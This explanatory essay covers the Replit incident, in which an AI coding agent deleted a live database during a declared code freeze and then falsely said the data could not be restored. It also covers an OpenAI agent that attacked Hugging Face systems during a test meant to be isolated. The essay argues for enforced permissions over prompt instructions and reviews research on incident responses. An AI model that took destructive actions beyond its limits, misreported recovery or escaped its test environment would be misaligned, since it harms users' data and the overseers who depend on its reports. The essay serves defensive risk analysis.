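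Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no changes, and by SaaStr's count he had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

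The agent then produced a false statement that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented this, so the backup worked as a recovery control only because he didn't rely on the claim.

A freeze is a sensible control for people, who remember it and answer to a manager if they ignore it. For an agent, it is text in the model's input and affects only which commands the model is likely to produce. The agent's session also had access to the live database, so nothing stopped a destructive command from running once the model produced it. SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data. A record of the tools and data the agent could reach would have shown this, if someone had checked how the platform worked.

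If an agent breaks an instruction with probability *p* each time it could do so, the chance of at least one breach in *n* opportunities is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 opportunities has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 opportunities. Coding agents have improved greatly since July 2025, so *p*, the chance of a violation at each opportunity, may now be much smaller, but they also carry out far longer tasks. Repeating the warning eleven times may lower *p*, but it does not create eleven controls because all the warnings act on the same link in the chain. One of the IBM developers made a similar point, saying that an agent can violate the rules in its prompt, so they are "not really constraints".

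By contrast, if the agent's account has no permission to change the live database, the database rejects the command whatever the model produces. IMDA advises organisations not to let agents write to tables in sensitive databases unless strictly necessary. Its framework also lists prompting an agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions, which is easy to do but has the same weakness as Lemkin's warnings.

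Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes.

| Announced change | What it acts on | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live data, with the agent limited to the first by default | The agent's command reaching live data | Older apps until Replit moved them, and changes that reach live data when the user publishes the app |
| Easier restoration of earlier versions | How long the data stays lost | Anything entered since the last saved version |
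| A mode in which the agent only plans and discusses | Unwanted changes while the user is asking questions | A freeze while the agent is working on the code, which SaaStr thought users still couldn't enforce |
| Access for the agent to Replit's own documentation | False statements about recovery | Cases in which the model still gets it wrong |

The first change addresses the deletion most directly. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said Replit had started rolling it out "to prevent this categorically". It began as a beta release (Digital Watch, *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*), so customers could not tell from the announcement alone whether a particular app had the protection.

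Replit's current documentation page *Development and production databases* states that the agent can read the live database but can't change it. When a user publishes an update, however, the live database also gets any structural changes the agent made to the development database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the live data in that column is lost. The agent can no longer delete live data by itself, but live data can still be lost if a user approves its changes carelessly.

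The protection also took time to reach everyone. Under the old system, an app and a copy made from it could share one database, and Replit did not shut these databases down until 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the incident. The documentation still explains how to check whether an app's development and live versions share a database. It also describes apps that connect to a database outside Replit, and the owners of those apps need to check separately what the agent can do there.

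Enforced permissions can't replace every instruction. The travel company's bank can reject payments above €200, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a €150 refund. The company still depends on instructions and checks for judgements like that.

Technical barriers can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI discusses the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team that relies on isolation should therefore retest the isolation whenever it installs a more capable model.

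### What incident reports can show

An incident at another company is a good reason to review one's own controls, but that company's response may not be the right one to copy. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract and classify the actions people took after AI incidents. They covered 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, with one news article for each entry.

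The model found no reported response in 2,803 entries, or 29%, some of which didn't describe an AI incident. Depending on the database, investigations of the incident appeared in 30% to 43% of the entries the model classified, and action by courts, police or regulators in 34% to 45%. Restrictions on the system or its use appeared in 20% to 25%, and denials or other defensive responses in 3% to 4%.

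These figures reflect what the press reports, so they can help a team list possible responses but are a poor guide to what companies do most often. Lawsuits are public, but a company may retrain a model or tighten a permission without telling anyone. The press rarely covers a company's silence, so Popchanovska and colleagues think their figure for avoidance and denial is too low. The same incident can also appear in more than one database.

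The figures are even less useful for judging whether a response worked. The study counts promises together with completed actions because news articles often describe them in the same words. In January 2023, the technology news site CNET told its staff that it would stop using AI to generate articles. An article written that month would have recorded a correction, but by February CNET was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

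Using a language model to extract statements from articles adds errors. In a check of 100 entries, a second model judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the article. Most of the others left out a qualification or who made the claim, so a company's account of its own repairs can be recorded as fact. One entry, about false claims ChatGPT made about a Norwegian man, was labeled as involving a restricted system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product.

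One record of the Replit incident contains a similar error. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in the largest of the three databases, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone who used that entry to judge recovery controls would count a successful recovery as a failure.

Even after a confirmed repair, a year without a failure is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a certain failure happens at random about once a year, a company has a 37% chance of a year without one even if its repair does nothing. That chance falls to 5% if the failure happens about three times a year, so a year without failures is more informative when the failure was frequent than when it was rare. Companies also tend to change several things at once after an incident, as Replit did, so a lower failure rate wouldn't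 show which change caused it.

Popchanovska and colleagues want future research to link responses to outcomes, such as whether the failure recurs and how long the harm lasts. A single deployer can get better evidence sooner by trying to reproduce the failure. After a repair like Replit's, a customer could add a dummy record to the live database and try to delete it using the agent's own account. Asking the agent to delete it would be a weaker test, because the agent might refuse once and comply later. If the database rejects the command, the permission works for that app in its current configuration. The customer can repeat the test after the next update.
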